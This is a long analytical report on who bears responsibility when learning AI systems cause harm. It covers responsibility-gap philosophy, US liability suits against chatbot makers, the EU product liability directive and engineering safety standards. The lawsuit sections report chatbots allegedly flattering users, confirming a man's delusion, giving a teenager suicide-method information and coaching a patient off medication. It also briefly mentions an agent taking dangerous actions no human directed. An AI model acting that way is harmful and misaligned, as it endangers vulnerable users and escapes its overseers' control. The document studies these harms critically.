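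Matthias contrasts this with a group of sixteen elevators in a ninety-floor tower. During a week-long conference on floor 34, the elevators should learn to wait there, and afterwards they should unlearn it. They learn by experimenting, so some errors are unavoidable. If an elevator then strands an executive for half an hour and he misses an important meeting, the manufacturer can reply that it could not have predicted or prevented that delay. Samuel had held that everything that comes out of a machine was put there by someone, but on Matthias's account some of it comes from the conditions in the building where the machine operates.

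Matthias did not think we could do without such machines, because fixed programs cannot handle tasks like traffic control or exploring other planets. He concluded that we would have to find a new way to deal with the gap, in both moral practice and legislation.

The argument is most convincing for systems that continue to learn after release. Matthias thought that even a fully trained neural network is a black box, but he accepted that people can test its behaviour, and the results will remain valid afterwards. The argument also depends on considering control over each event separately. A manufacturer that cannot predict a particular delay may still be able to set a maximum waiting time, limit how much the elevators experiment, or provide a way to switch the learning off.

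### Replies to the gap

In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman sorts the replies into three groups. Some philosophers doubt that technology creates responsibility gaps, others accept that the gaps exist but see little reason to worry, and the rest think they are a real concern.

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard rejects the assumption that there is a responsibility gap, which he finds among both pessimists who want to halt or scale back AI and optimists who hope to bridge the gap. He sees responsibility as a practice that can adapt to new technology. This is plausible, since people learned to hold companies responsible although a company has no mind. But that took institutions and a good deal of argument, so a practice that can adapt may not have done so yet.

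A more direct reply is that the maker controlled the decision to release the machine. Matthias almost concedes this in a footnote. He allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning elevators if the manual did not properly warn of the dangers, but he calls this "a different point" and adds that there may have been no safe alternative. It is a different point, but it is very important to the question of who should have prevented the harm. There is also often an alternative; for example, a company whose chatbot flatters people could have released the version it had before it began tuning on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

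Matthias also dismisses statistics as a way to settle who is responsible, because even if 97% of elevators perform almost perfectly, that doesn't rule out errors. He is right that we can't tell from a failure rate whether anyone could have prevented a particular delay. But somebody deciding whether to release a product needs this kind of figure.

Even so, a decision to release a system can be reasonable and still end badly. Bridges occasionally collapse although everybody took proper care, and we accept that nobody is to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, discuss a proposal by Simpson and Müller to treat AI in the same way, provided that its makers reduce both the total risk and the risk to each person as far as is technologically feasible. They object that this comes close to assuming what it needs to prove, because nobody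 has settled what reasonable care means for AI. The objection is fair, but the comparison with bridges still has some use, since engineers had to work out standards for bridges too.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that Matthias identified only one of four problems. Applied to the systems in earlier examples, they look like this:

| Kind of responsibility | What it requires | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
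| Culpability | Accepting blame for wrongdoing | No single employee could have predicted the reply that harmed the man |
| Moral accountability | Explaining one's reasons to other people | The chatbot's developers cannot explain to his family why it agreed with him |
| Public accountability | Explaining official decisions to citizens | A police force cannot explain its patrols because a private vendor keeps the software secret |
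| Active responsibility | Working to prevent harm and promote shared values | Engineers watch the approval ratings and never ask what the chatbot does to unwell users |

They argue that the gap in culpability is older than machine learning. Large organisations have long caused harm to which many people contributed a little and for which nobody was clearly to blame. Machine learning makes this worse because any individual finds it harder to foresee or explain what the system does.

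This division matters for the dispute between the framings because one gap can occur without the others. Suppose Matthias is right that nobody deserves blame for the first delusion that a chatbot reinforced. The company can still owe the family an explanation, and it certainly has a duty to look for other cases. The design framing needs only that duty to prevent harm, so it can hold even if Matthias is right about blame. Finding other cases also makes it much harder for the company to claim that it could not have known.

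They propose designing for "meaningful human control", which covers the people and institutions around a system as well as its software. The system should respond to the relevant human reasons and suit the abilities of the people involved. They present this as a sketch, and it doesn't help much in deciding how much of the work belongs to the maker.

### Where responsibility lands in practice

Developers have to decide what they will treat as their own responsibility. In *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019) interviewed six people at five companies that develop AI, ranging from firms with fewer than 25 employees to one with over 100,000. All six said taking ethics into account was useful, but none said their development practices did so.

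Most respondents could name some step their company had taken to prevent or limit harm, but they thought users were responsible for staying safe after that. They expected a doctor, for example, to make an informed decision and not just follow the system's suggestion. They also believed that users would gain little from technical details. One respondent, whose system advised workers in a paper plant, said the workers didn't know what happened inside it and didn't need to. Vakkuri and colleagues point out the tension between expecting users to judge the system's output critically and seeing little reason to show them how it worked.

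It would be unfair to conclude that these developers didn't care. A worker who knows a paper plant well may be able to recognise a bad suggestion without understanding neural networks. The respondent who worked on medical software also felt personally responsible for the people it affected. But the developers mostly thought of harm as physical injury, so they could easily overlook a chatbot that slowly distorts somebody's beliefs.

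Their answers also count against the idea that makers of learning systems have lost control. The medical developer's team had removed some functions to make the system more predictable, and said it had so far been able to explain every faulty result. Other respondents ran pilots before a full release, restricted the system to confined spaces or kept backup systems. These measures can limit errors that nobody can predict individually.

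Six interviews can't establish what the industry thinks. All the companies were Finnish or took part through their Finnish branches, and the study predates today's general-purpose chatbots. The developers were also discussing hypothetical failures, so their answers don't show whom these companies would blame after a real one.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines what happened after real accidents. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish uses "moral crumple zone" to describe a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had only limited control over it. Blaming the nearest human operator protects the technology's reputation.

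One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, and the aircraft stalled. When the nose was at its steepest, the computer rejected the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. The manufacturer had already begun replacing sensors of this kind, but not yet on this aircraft.

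Elish doesn't deny that the pilots made serious mistakes, but she argues that the certification rules left little room to blame anything else. Under those rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, even though research has found that people are bad at taking over suddenly in an emergency. The autopilot met its specification, so only the pilots appeared to have failed. A narrow specification can therefore make a design problem look like an operator's error.

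Something similar happened after the fatal crash of the Uber car whose emergency brake the engineers had switched off. Within days, the police chief in Tempe, Arizona, told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault, and did not rule out charges against the safety driver Uber had put behind the wheel. Video showed the driver looking down shortly before the crash, so she was partly to blame. But investigators did not publish their preliminary findings on the software until two months later.

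Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses. When technicians typed commands quickly in a certain incorrect order, the machine delivered a dose but reported that it had not, so the technicians delivered another. The press blamed the computer, Elish suggests, because the technicians had no way to see the fault and because the public learned of the accidents only after months of investigation had traced them to the manufacturer.

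Elish chose a handful of cases to explain an idea, so they can't show how often operators get more blame than they deserve. She was also writing about public perceptions, mainly in America, and the autopilot on Flight 447 was not a learning system. Her analysis may still fit chatbots quite well, but the person nearest to a chatbot is usually the user, who may also be the one it harmed. Anyone who sees the transcript can quote the strange things he typed, but only the company can examine the ratings from a great many other people that taught the chatbot to agree with him.

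## How does liability law choose between a design defect and misuse?

In American civil cases, each side can demand the other's internal documents before trial, including company records that users never see. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that lawyers suing OpenAI will ask for its safety evaluations and any evidence that it knew of the risks. But a judge may dismiss the suit early unless the family suing has a legal claim that applies to a chatbot.

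The two kinds of claim that matter most here are strict product liability and negligence. Strict product liability makes the maker of a defective product pay for the injuries it causes, however careful the maker was. A company is liable for negligence only if it was careless, but it can be liable even if what caused the harm doesn't count as a product.

### Two tests for a defective design

If a single car leaves the factory with a cracked brake disc, it has a manufacturing defect. A design defect is a danger present in every unit because of how the maker designed it, such as brakes too weak for the car's weight. If a chatbot's learned tendency to flatter is a defect, it is a design defect.

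Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court limited this test to matters that people can judge from everyday experience. Drivers expect a car not to explode at a red light, but few know how its wheel assembly should behave in a collision. Jurors probably have firm views on whether a chatbot should help a child hurt himself, but are unlikely to have any on how much weight a reward model should give to approval.

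The risk-utility test compares the danger of a design with what it would cost to make the product safer. The American Law Institute, an influential body of lawyers and judges, published a version in 1998 that requires the injured person to show that the maker could have adopted a reasonable alternative design. In California, plaintiffs have had a lighter burden since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Once they show that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

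Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users and seriously harms 1 in 100,000 of them each year. If we value each of those 100 injuries at \$5 million, the expected harm is \$500 million a year. A redesign that cost \$60 million a year would break even if it prevented 12% of the harm. If it prevented 40%, it would save \$200 million, so the test would require it. If it prevented only 10%, it would save \$50 million, and the company could reasonably leave the chatbot as it was.

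The cost of a redesign includes any value that users lose. If a more argumentative chatbot is worth \$10 a year less to each of the 10 million users, the redesign costs \$160 million in total and must prevent at least 32% of the harm to be worthwhile. The design test therefore accounts for the complaint that a safer design burdens everyone for the sake of a few.

### Why foreseeable misuse rarely defeats a claim

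Ray Barker, a substitute operator, was hurt while using a high-lift loader, a machine for raising heavy loads, on uneven ground. The defendants argued that the loader was not meant for such terrain and that he lacked experience. The trial judge told the jury to consider whether the loader was unreasonably dangerous for its intended use, and the jury found for the defendants. The California Supreme Court reversed the judgment, partly because a maker has to allow for some misuse of its products and take reasonable precautions against it.

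Under California's standard jury instructions, misuse is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it, and should therefore count as the sole cause of the harm. Without this limit, a maker could escape liability by describing the intended use narrowly. Breaking the terms of use is not enough by itself to establish the defence.

The rule can change the result of the risk-utility test. Suppose that 80% of the harm in the example comes from uses that the company's terms forbid:

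| Harm that counts | Saved if the redesign prevents 40% | Saved if the redesign prevents 10% |
|---|---|---|
| All foreseeable harm, \$500 million | \$200 million: required | \$50 million: not required |
| Only harm from permitted uses, \$100 million | \$40 million: not required | \$10 million: not required |

A court should count the forbidden uses because they are foreseeable. If a company could exclude them from the calculation, it would have no duty to make the redesign, even though the redesign would save 40 people a year.

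Misuse matters more when a jury sets the damages. California, like most states, lets jurors divide responsibility between the parties, so a plaintiff with \$5 million in losses who was 30% at fault recovers \$3.5 million. A court can therefore hold both that a product was badly designed and that the user was careless.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine was 16 when he killed himself in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August. Their *Complaint* (2025) alleges that Adam began by using ChatGPT for schoolwork and within months was confiding suicidal thoughts to it. It also alleges that ChatGPT gave him information about methods and discouraged him from letting his family notice.

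The Raines attribute this to design choices in GPT-4o, the model he used. It remembered personal details by default, imitated human empathy, flattered users and encouraged them to keep talking. They also allege that OpenAI gave the model contradictory instructions, to refuse requests about self-harm but also to assume that users had good intentions and not ask them to clarify. If that is accurate, the fault lay in the written specification, and a model that followed its instructions as well as it could might still have failed.

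The Raines say OpenAI already had an alternative design. ChatGPT refused requests for copyrighted text such as song lyrics, but it never ended a conversation with Adam. OpenAI's monitoring software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90% confidence. The argument is clever because a company can hardly call a safeguard impossible when it uses a similar one elsewhere. But the comparison is imperfect, because cutting off somebody in a crisis might make things worse, while refusing to print lyrics hurts nobody. The Raines also propose notifying parents and directing the user to human help, which would answer part of this objection.

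In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death, according to Booth (2025) in *ChatGPT firm blames boy's suicide on 'misuse' of its technology*. To the extent that anything could count as a cause, OpenAI blamed his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". It added that its terms prohibited asking for advice about self-harm and told users not to rely on the output as their only source of truth.

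The kinds of use on OpenAI's list have very different legal effects. Unforeseeable use could defeat the claim, while unauthorised use would usually only help to reduce the damages. A company will also struggle to argue that a use was unforeseeable when its own terms forbid it, because the ban suggests that the company foresaw it. The Raines quote Altman as acknowledging that teenagers used ChatGPT "as a therapist, a life coach". OpenAI's denial of causation is stronger because it doesn't depend on misuse. The company says its answer includes difficult facts about Adam's mental health and life circumstances, and a jury could decide that these, rather than the chatbot, explain his death.

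Causation can be hard for plaintiffs to prove even when the risk-utility test favours them. In the worked example, a redesign that prevents 40% of the harm is plainly worth its cost. But a family usually has to show that the defect more likely than not contributed to their own loss, and if the only evidence is that the redesign would save 40 victims in 100, it probably would not have saved their relative. A transcript can help, because experts could give the redesigned chatbot the same conversation up to the most damaging reply and measure how often it responds differently.

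National Law Review reports a related doubt about language models in general, that nobody can trace a particular reply to a particular piece of programming. This makes it hard to name the defective part, but the alternative design can be a different reward or a filter placed after the model, rather than a corrected line of code. Engineers can compare how the original and the alternative behave without explaining how either produces its replies.

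### Is a chatbot a product?

Raine is now one of many similar cases. The order in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brought twelve suits together on 3 February as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431, so that one judge could manage them. OpenAI supported the move and Matthew Raine opposed it. The order also paused any challenge to the claims' legal soundness until the cases had a trial judge.

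The proceeding included about two dozen suits in July, when lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). It included 33 by 1 December (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). Judge Ethan Schulman, who now presides, had approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs by August (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Such steps organise the litigation but don't decide whether ChatGPT was defective.

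One of the suits closely resembles the example of the man with the street lights, except that someone else also died. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Both estates have sued separately, alleging that ChatGPT confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. In April 2026 a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, let the suit by Soelberg's estate continue alongside hers, Legal Newsline reported. The ruling concerned only whether the two cases overlapped too much. Adams will be harder to blame for misuse because the claim is about what the chatbot told her son.

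In the coordinated cases, OpenAI has described ChatGPT as a "software based service". *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that strict product liability does not apply to services, and that American courts have typically treated software as a service. According to National Law Review, it would be decisive if a court agreed with OpenAI on this point. That seems too strong, because such a ruling would end the strict liability claims, but the Raines also allege negligence.

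The clearest ruling against such a defence came in a case against another company, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. The mother of a 14-year-old boy sued after he used the Character AI chatbot and killed himself, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the suit (ABC7 News, *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot*, 2025). The judge treated the chatbot as a product because the mother's allegations concerned specific design features. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that its output was speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution.

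Early rulings like this one take the plaintiff's allegations as true. In a tentative ruling in *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc* (McLaughlin, 2023), a California judge said that alleging the Uber app was a product was enough for the case to continue, and that proving it would come later. A California trial court's ruling also doesn't bind other courts, so each judge in the chatbot cases can decide the question independently.

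Plaintiffs have also begun to use OpenAI's published specification, the Model Spec, as evidence. Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, died in February 2026 after ChatGPT allegedly drew up a 25-day plan for her to stop her medication. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, her parents point out that the Model Spec doesn't let users override its rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but gives less authority to its guidance on medical advice. OpenAI called the death heartbreaking and said she had used a model it has since withdrawn. The parents' argument may discourage companies from publishing detailed requirements, since these show opponents which stricter rules a company could have adopted.

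### When the user meant harm

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025 for violent content but had not told the police, and she later returned with a second account. Families, survivors, the province and the school district have filed 41 suits in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs say two OpenAI employees who reviewed the account thought the threat was credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities.

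Much of the litigation is about whether OpenAI's use controls were good enough. OpenAI replied in November that it had no duty to warn anybody, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). California requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients seriously threaten, but OpenAI said that neither it nor ChatGPT was a licensed therapist. It also said none of the account's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. It called ChatGPT a dynamic online service, not a static, tangible product, and argued that the First Amendment protects chatbot conversations.

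If the courts accepted all of this, the families couldn't sue over a defective product, because there would be no product, or over a failure to police misuse, because there would be no duty. OpenAI may still be right about the duty. Requiring companies to report every alarming conversation would expose many harmless people to the police, and American law has generally been slow to hold one party liable for another's crime.

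Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley had not yet ruled on these arguments when she ordered most of the conversations into the public record on 3 December. According to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026), she identified a central issue in the cases in her order: how ChatGPT responded to a user who said she was a minor and had mental health problems. That issue concerns the chatbot's design, even though the user later committed murder.

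OpenAI has taken a similar position in Florida, where victims and their families are suing it over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that it is not liable when criminals use factual information, according to *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026). This argument is more persuasive for a reply that states a bare fact than for one that encourages an attack, and the suits also allege encouragement. The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in late November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the amended claims too, according to *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026).

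### Suits by the states

State attorneys general can avoid the dispute over products by suing under consumer-protection law. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found long identical passages in the complaints. The states mainly allege that OpenAI told parents and other consumers its products were safe when they were not. They cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to keep them engaged. Iowa adds a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents.

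A state that sues over a misleading claim targets design indirectly, through the difference between the product and what the company said about it. The state doesn't have to prove which reply caused which death. But the company could resolve that complaint by promising less and leaving the chatbot unchanged, so this approach is weaker than a design-defect claim if the aim is a safer chatbot.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face break-in, among other things. His office alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI has described the attack as a warning that capable agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed".

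A California law limits how much that description could help a defendant. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. Matthias's elevator company therefore could not escape liability in California merely by saying that the elevators had learned by themselves to strand the executive.

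Under AB 316, a defendant can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm, that its system did not cause it, or that somebody else was partly at fault. The statute also does not rule out OpenAI's misuse defence in Raine, because OpenAI blames a person rather than an autonomous machine.

### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

The best evidence of how American juries treat harmful designs in learning systems comes from social media. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young woman who had used their platforms as a child, and awarded her millions of dollars. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains that the jury found the companies negligent in designing addictive features. The plaintiff therefore won on design without a ruling that Instagram is a product, though SCOCAblog argues that California should also recognize it as one.

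The companies asked the judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and on 9 June she refused. According to Mondaq, she found substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed the plaintiff "regardless of any of the content found on the platform". She had repeatedly told the jurors not to hold the companies liable for activities that federal law protects. She also found that a 2024 Supreme Court decision recognising platforms' First Amendment right to select and moderate content did not apply, because it had not addressed harm from design features.

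Meta expects to win on appeal. It says the plaintiff's theory is an improper way around the First Amendment and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, and no appeals court has decided the question yet. In August Meta also settled with state attorneys general over similar claims about young users, which could change how the company behaves but sets no legal precedent.

### Neutral tools and Section 230

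Congress passed Section 230 in 1996. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information someone else provided. If a user posts a libel on a forum, the victim can sue the user but generally not the forum. A service loses this protection if it helped develop the unlawful content.

In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court distinguished developing content from supplying "neutral tools". The site required people looking for a room to state their sex and sexual orientation and whether they had children, and used the answers to filter listings. The court held that Section 230 did not protect those questions and filters but did protect an open comments box, where users could write whatever they liked, including discriminatory demands.

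The same court extended this reasoning to recommendations in *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software Group* (2019). A man had died from fentanyl-laced heroin that he bought through a social network, which recommended groups to its users and notified them of replies. His mother argued that the site's algorithms had steered him to the dealer. The judges held that the recommendations and notifications were neutral tools because they worked the same way whatever users discussed.

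This neutrality is formal and, as with the patrol software, shows little about effects. A feed that learns to maximise viewing time may treat cookery and self-harm content identically as inputs and still show vulnerable teenagers far more self-harm content, if that keeps them watching.

Federal appeals courts now disagree about whether Section 230 protects a platform's learned recommendations. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a mother alleged that TikTok had recommended videos of a choking challenge to her ten-year-old daughter, who died attempting it. The Third Circuit held that the recommendations were TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 did not protect them. In *M.P. v. Meta Platforms* (2025), the Fourth Circuit held that the statute barred a claim that Facebook's algorithm had radicalised the man who murdered nine people at a Charleston church. The Supreme Court could have settled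 the question in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), but decided the case without interpreting Section 230.

Protection is therefore still substantial when the plaintiff's complaint is really about the posts a feed selected. It is weaker for features that could do harm whatever the posts contained, such as nighttime notifications or an endless feed. The Los Angeles order applies best to these features. A feed that learned to serve self-harm posts is harder to classify, because the company designed the objective but other people wrote the posts that did the damage.

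Section 230 is less of a problem in chatbot cases because the model generates the harmful text itself. According to Mondaq, it has not played a central role in the few individual injury suits against AI companies so far. A company might argue that the text derives from other people's writing in the training data, but that argument is hard to sustain when the reply is new. The First Amendment is likely the more important defence.

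### The European directive

The European Union has rewritten its product liability law to account for learning systems. Directive 2024/2853 is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, through laws that each member state has to pass. The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on the buyer's device or the maker's servers. OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service would therefore probably fail in Europe.

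Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This resembles the consumer-expectations test, but courts must consider a list of circumstances, including the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. According to the preamble, people may legitimately expect software to be designed to prevent hazardous behaviour, and a maker who builds a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. This is almost the opposite of Matthias's conclusion, because it holds the maker responsible for the decision to build an unpredictable machine.

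Courts must also consider reasonably foreseeable use. According to the preamble, this includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration or the predictable behaviour of children. A man who asks an office-writing chatbot about his medication would probably be covered. The maker cannot exclude its liability to him through the terms of use, though a court may reduce or refuse his compensation if he was partly at fault.

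Makers could traditionally defend themselves by showing that a product was probably sound when they first sold it. Under the directive, this defence fails if the defect came from software, an update or the lack of an update needed for safety, as long as these were within the maker's control. If a company releases a chatbot that behaves well and six months later tunes it on users' ratings until it flatters them, the company cannot rely on the chatbot's good behaviour at launch. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI tried to escape product liability by calling ChatGPT dynamic, but in Europe a maker that can keep changing its product is liable for longer.

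A maker can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under the maker's control. Member states may remove this defence in some circumstances. The defence is already of little use for flattery, because many researchers have described the problem.

The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and may presume a defect if the maker refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or the link is likely. How much this helps claimants will depend on national judges, who have yet to apply it.

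The directive provides compensation only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and loss of data. Discrimination and purely financial loss do not qualify by themselves. The directive could help the man with the street lights if his illness got worse, but not a woman whom an advertising system never showed a job, or shoppers who overpaid because two pricing programs had learned not to compete.

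## What do safety standards and regulators already put in the specification?

Courts mostly compensate people after they have been hurt, but engineers who build aircraft, cars and medical devices have to decide in advance what a product must not do. They had to deal with predictable human error long before developers tuned chatbots on users' ratings.

### Accidents in which nothing broke

Engineers traditionally explained accidents by the failure of a part, such as a burst pipe or a cracked axle. Nancy Leveson, an aeronautics professor at MIT, thinks this approach works badly for software. In *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems*, she calls for accident models that also cover interactions between components, even when no component has failed.

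Thomas (2018) uses the battery fires on the Boeing 787 as an example to teach her approach. One computer monitored the battery bay for smoke and was supposed to start fans and open valves to vent it. Another managed electrical power, and when it detected that a battery was draining fast, it began to shut down electronics, including the ventilation, so the smoke could not be directed out of the cabin. Thomas (2016) notes that the software had met all its requirements and that the requirements were unsafe. Each rule looks sensible by itself, and an engineer who checked each computer against its own specification would have passed both.

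*Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements*, a set of slides, traces most software-related accidents to flawed requirements. According to the slides, reliable software can be unsafe because it correctly does something dangerous, its requirements omit something that safety depends on, or it does more than anybody specified. A chatbot that confirms a delusion may be an example of the second problem, if its maker asked for helpful answers and never mentioned false beliefs.

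Safety and reliability are different properties. A car that won't start is unreliable but safe. Leveson, quoted in the trade magazine Control, called safety "an emergent property that arises when components interact within a larger context". On this view, nobody can establish that a reward model is safe by examining it alone. The people who use the system are part of the context, so the analysis should include their predictable mistakes.

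Nancy Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* starts from the losses that people refuse to accept. Engineers then draw the boundaries of the system, identify its hazards, and turn them into requirements. In STPA, the hazard analysis method she developed, they also consider how each action meant to keep the system safe could itself be unsafe. For example, a chatbot that can show a helpline number might fail to show it to somebody in danger, show it to somebody who would find it insulting, show it too late, or stop showing it too soon. An engineer can write a requirement against each of these failures without predicting what any particular user will type.

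Designing for human error is an old practice. *Beyond Normal Accidents* (2026) gives the example of colour-coded wires with matching plugs and sockets, which make it harder for a technician to connect the wrong ones. Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, says a rival theorist's account of what safety engineers do bears little or no resemblance to their practice over at least 70 years.

The claim that most software accidents come from flawed requirements is hard to test, because after almost any accident somebody can write down a requirement that would have prevented it. And if we count users, managers and regulators as part of the system, nearly every harm becomes a design failure of some kind, as it does under the wider definitions of "specification".

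### Bridges that stay up

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, points out that civil engineers treat staying up as part of what a bridge is, not as a separate speciality. He wants AI developers to think of safety in the same way. He also wants regulators to require approval for dangerous systems before release, as they do for aircraft, instead of fining companies after a disaster.

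The comparison is persuasive about who is responsible for safety, but less helpful about how to achieve it. The designer of a road bridge knows roughly how heavy lorries get and how hard the wind blows, so she can add a margin and put up a weight limit for anything heavier. Nobody has a comparable list of loads for a general assistant, which may receive a tax form, a love letter or the theory about the street lights. It also isn't clear what a margin would mean for an assistant, because contradicting people twice as often as necessary wouldn't be useful in the way that extra strength in a bridge is.

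Bridge engineers are sometimes wrong about loads too. When London's Millennium Bridge opened in June 2000, it swayed slightly sideways, and people adjusted their steps to keep their balance, which made it sway more. The pedestrians were using the bridge as intended, and no part of it had failed. The operators first limited how many people could cross at once, then closed the bridge so that engineers could fit dampers. Competent designers had not anticipated this feedback loop, and they fixed it by changing the structure rather than relying on people to walk differently.

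### A driver who looks away

ISO 26262, carmakers' main safety standard for electronics, deals with malfunctions and assumes that the intended function is safe. But a car that partly drives itself can work exactly as designed and still hit a wall that its camera couldn't recognise. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), also called ISO 21448, covers such hazards. They come from what the standard calls functional insufficiencies, which are gaps in the specification or limits in the system's performance.

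An insufficiency may do no harm until a condition such as low sun or reasonably foreseeable misuse triggers it. ISO mentions drivers who stop paying attention to a Level 2 system, which steers and controls speed but needs constant supervision, and drivers who think a function is on when it is off. Engineers therefore have to analyse the weak camera and the inattentive driver together.

Consider a hazard like the one that killed a Tesla driver in Mountain View, California, in 2018. A motorway divides, the painted lines spread apart around a concrete barrier, and the car steers towards the barrier while its driver looks at his phone. American investigators cited the limits of the system, the driver's distraction, and Tesla's ineffective monitoring of his attention. Engineers following ISO 21448 would take such a hazard through roughly these steps:

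1. They specify where the car may steer itself, what the driver must do, and what the sensors can't see.
2. They identify the hazard, here steering towards a barrier, and decide how much remaining risk is acceptable.
3. They look for weaknesses and triggers, such as worn paint, lines that divide, and a driver who has stopped watching.
4. They change the function. They might improve the lane detection, stop the system from working near such places, hand control back earlier, or add a camera that watches the driver's eyes.
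5. They test the situations they know about and search for ones they don't.
6. They decide whether to release the car, and afterwards they monitor it on the road.

Some invented numbers show why it matters to include the driver. Suppose a company's cars pass such places 2 million times a year and misread the lines once in 10,000 passes, or 200 times. An attentive driver fails to correct 1% of these errors and a distracted driver fails to correct 70%. If drivers are distracted 10% of the time, the expected number of crashes is

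$$200 \times (0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.7) = 15.8.$$

An analyst who treated distraction as the driver's own affair would expect only two crashes, and might let the company release the car.

| Change to the car | Expected crashes a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Better lane detection, with half as many errors | 7.9 |
| An eye camera that cuts distraction from 10% to 2% | 4.8 |
| Both | 2.4 |

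In this example, the measure against misuse does more to reduce harm than the measure against the car's own error, and the company can build either into the car.

The standard does exclude deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use, which ISO calls feature abuse. A draft reproduced by GlobalSpec gives the example of using a substitute hand to fool the sensor that checks whether the driver is holding the wheel. The exclusion depends on the driver's intention, not on what the maker could foresee. Carmakers can now foresee this trick, because some drivers have hung weights on their steering wheels, and in 2018 American regulators told a company to stop selling a device for the purpose.

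ISO 21448 applies to both learned and hand-written software. For learned components, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends both earlier standards. Engineers who follow it have to specify, design, check and maintain their data sets. For the dividing motorway, they might require training images of barriers in low sun with worn paint. ISO/PAS 8800 also covers retraining, including new validation and approval before the changed component goes back into cars. An annex works through an example using Leveson's method.

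But ISO acknowledges that the uses of AI are too varied, and the technology changes too fast, for it to set detailed requirements that would make the remaining risk acceptably low. Each maker has to make its own argument that its component is safe enough. That seems realistic, but it leaves a lot to the judgement of the maker and whoever reviews the argument. ISO has already marked both documents for revision.

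### What the EU's AI Act asks of providers

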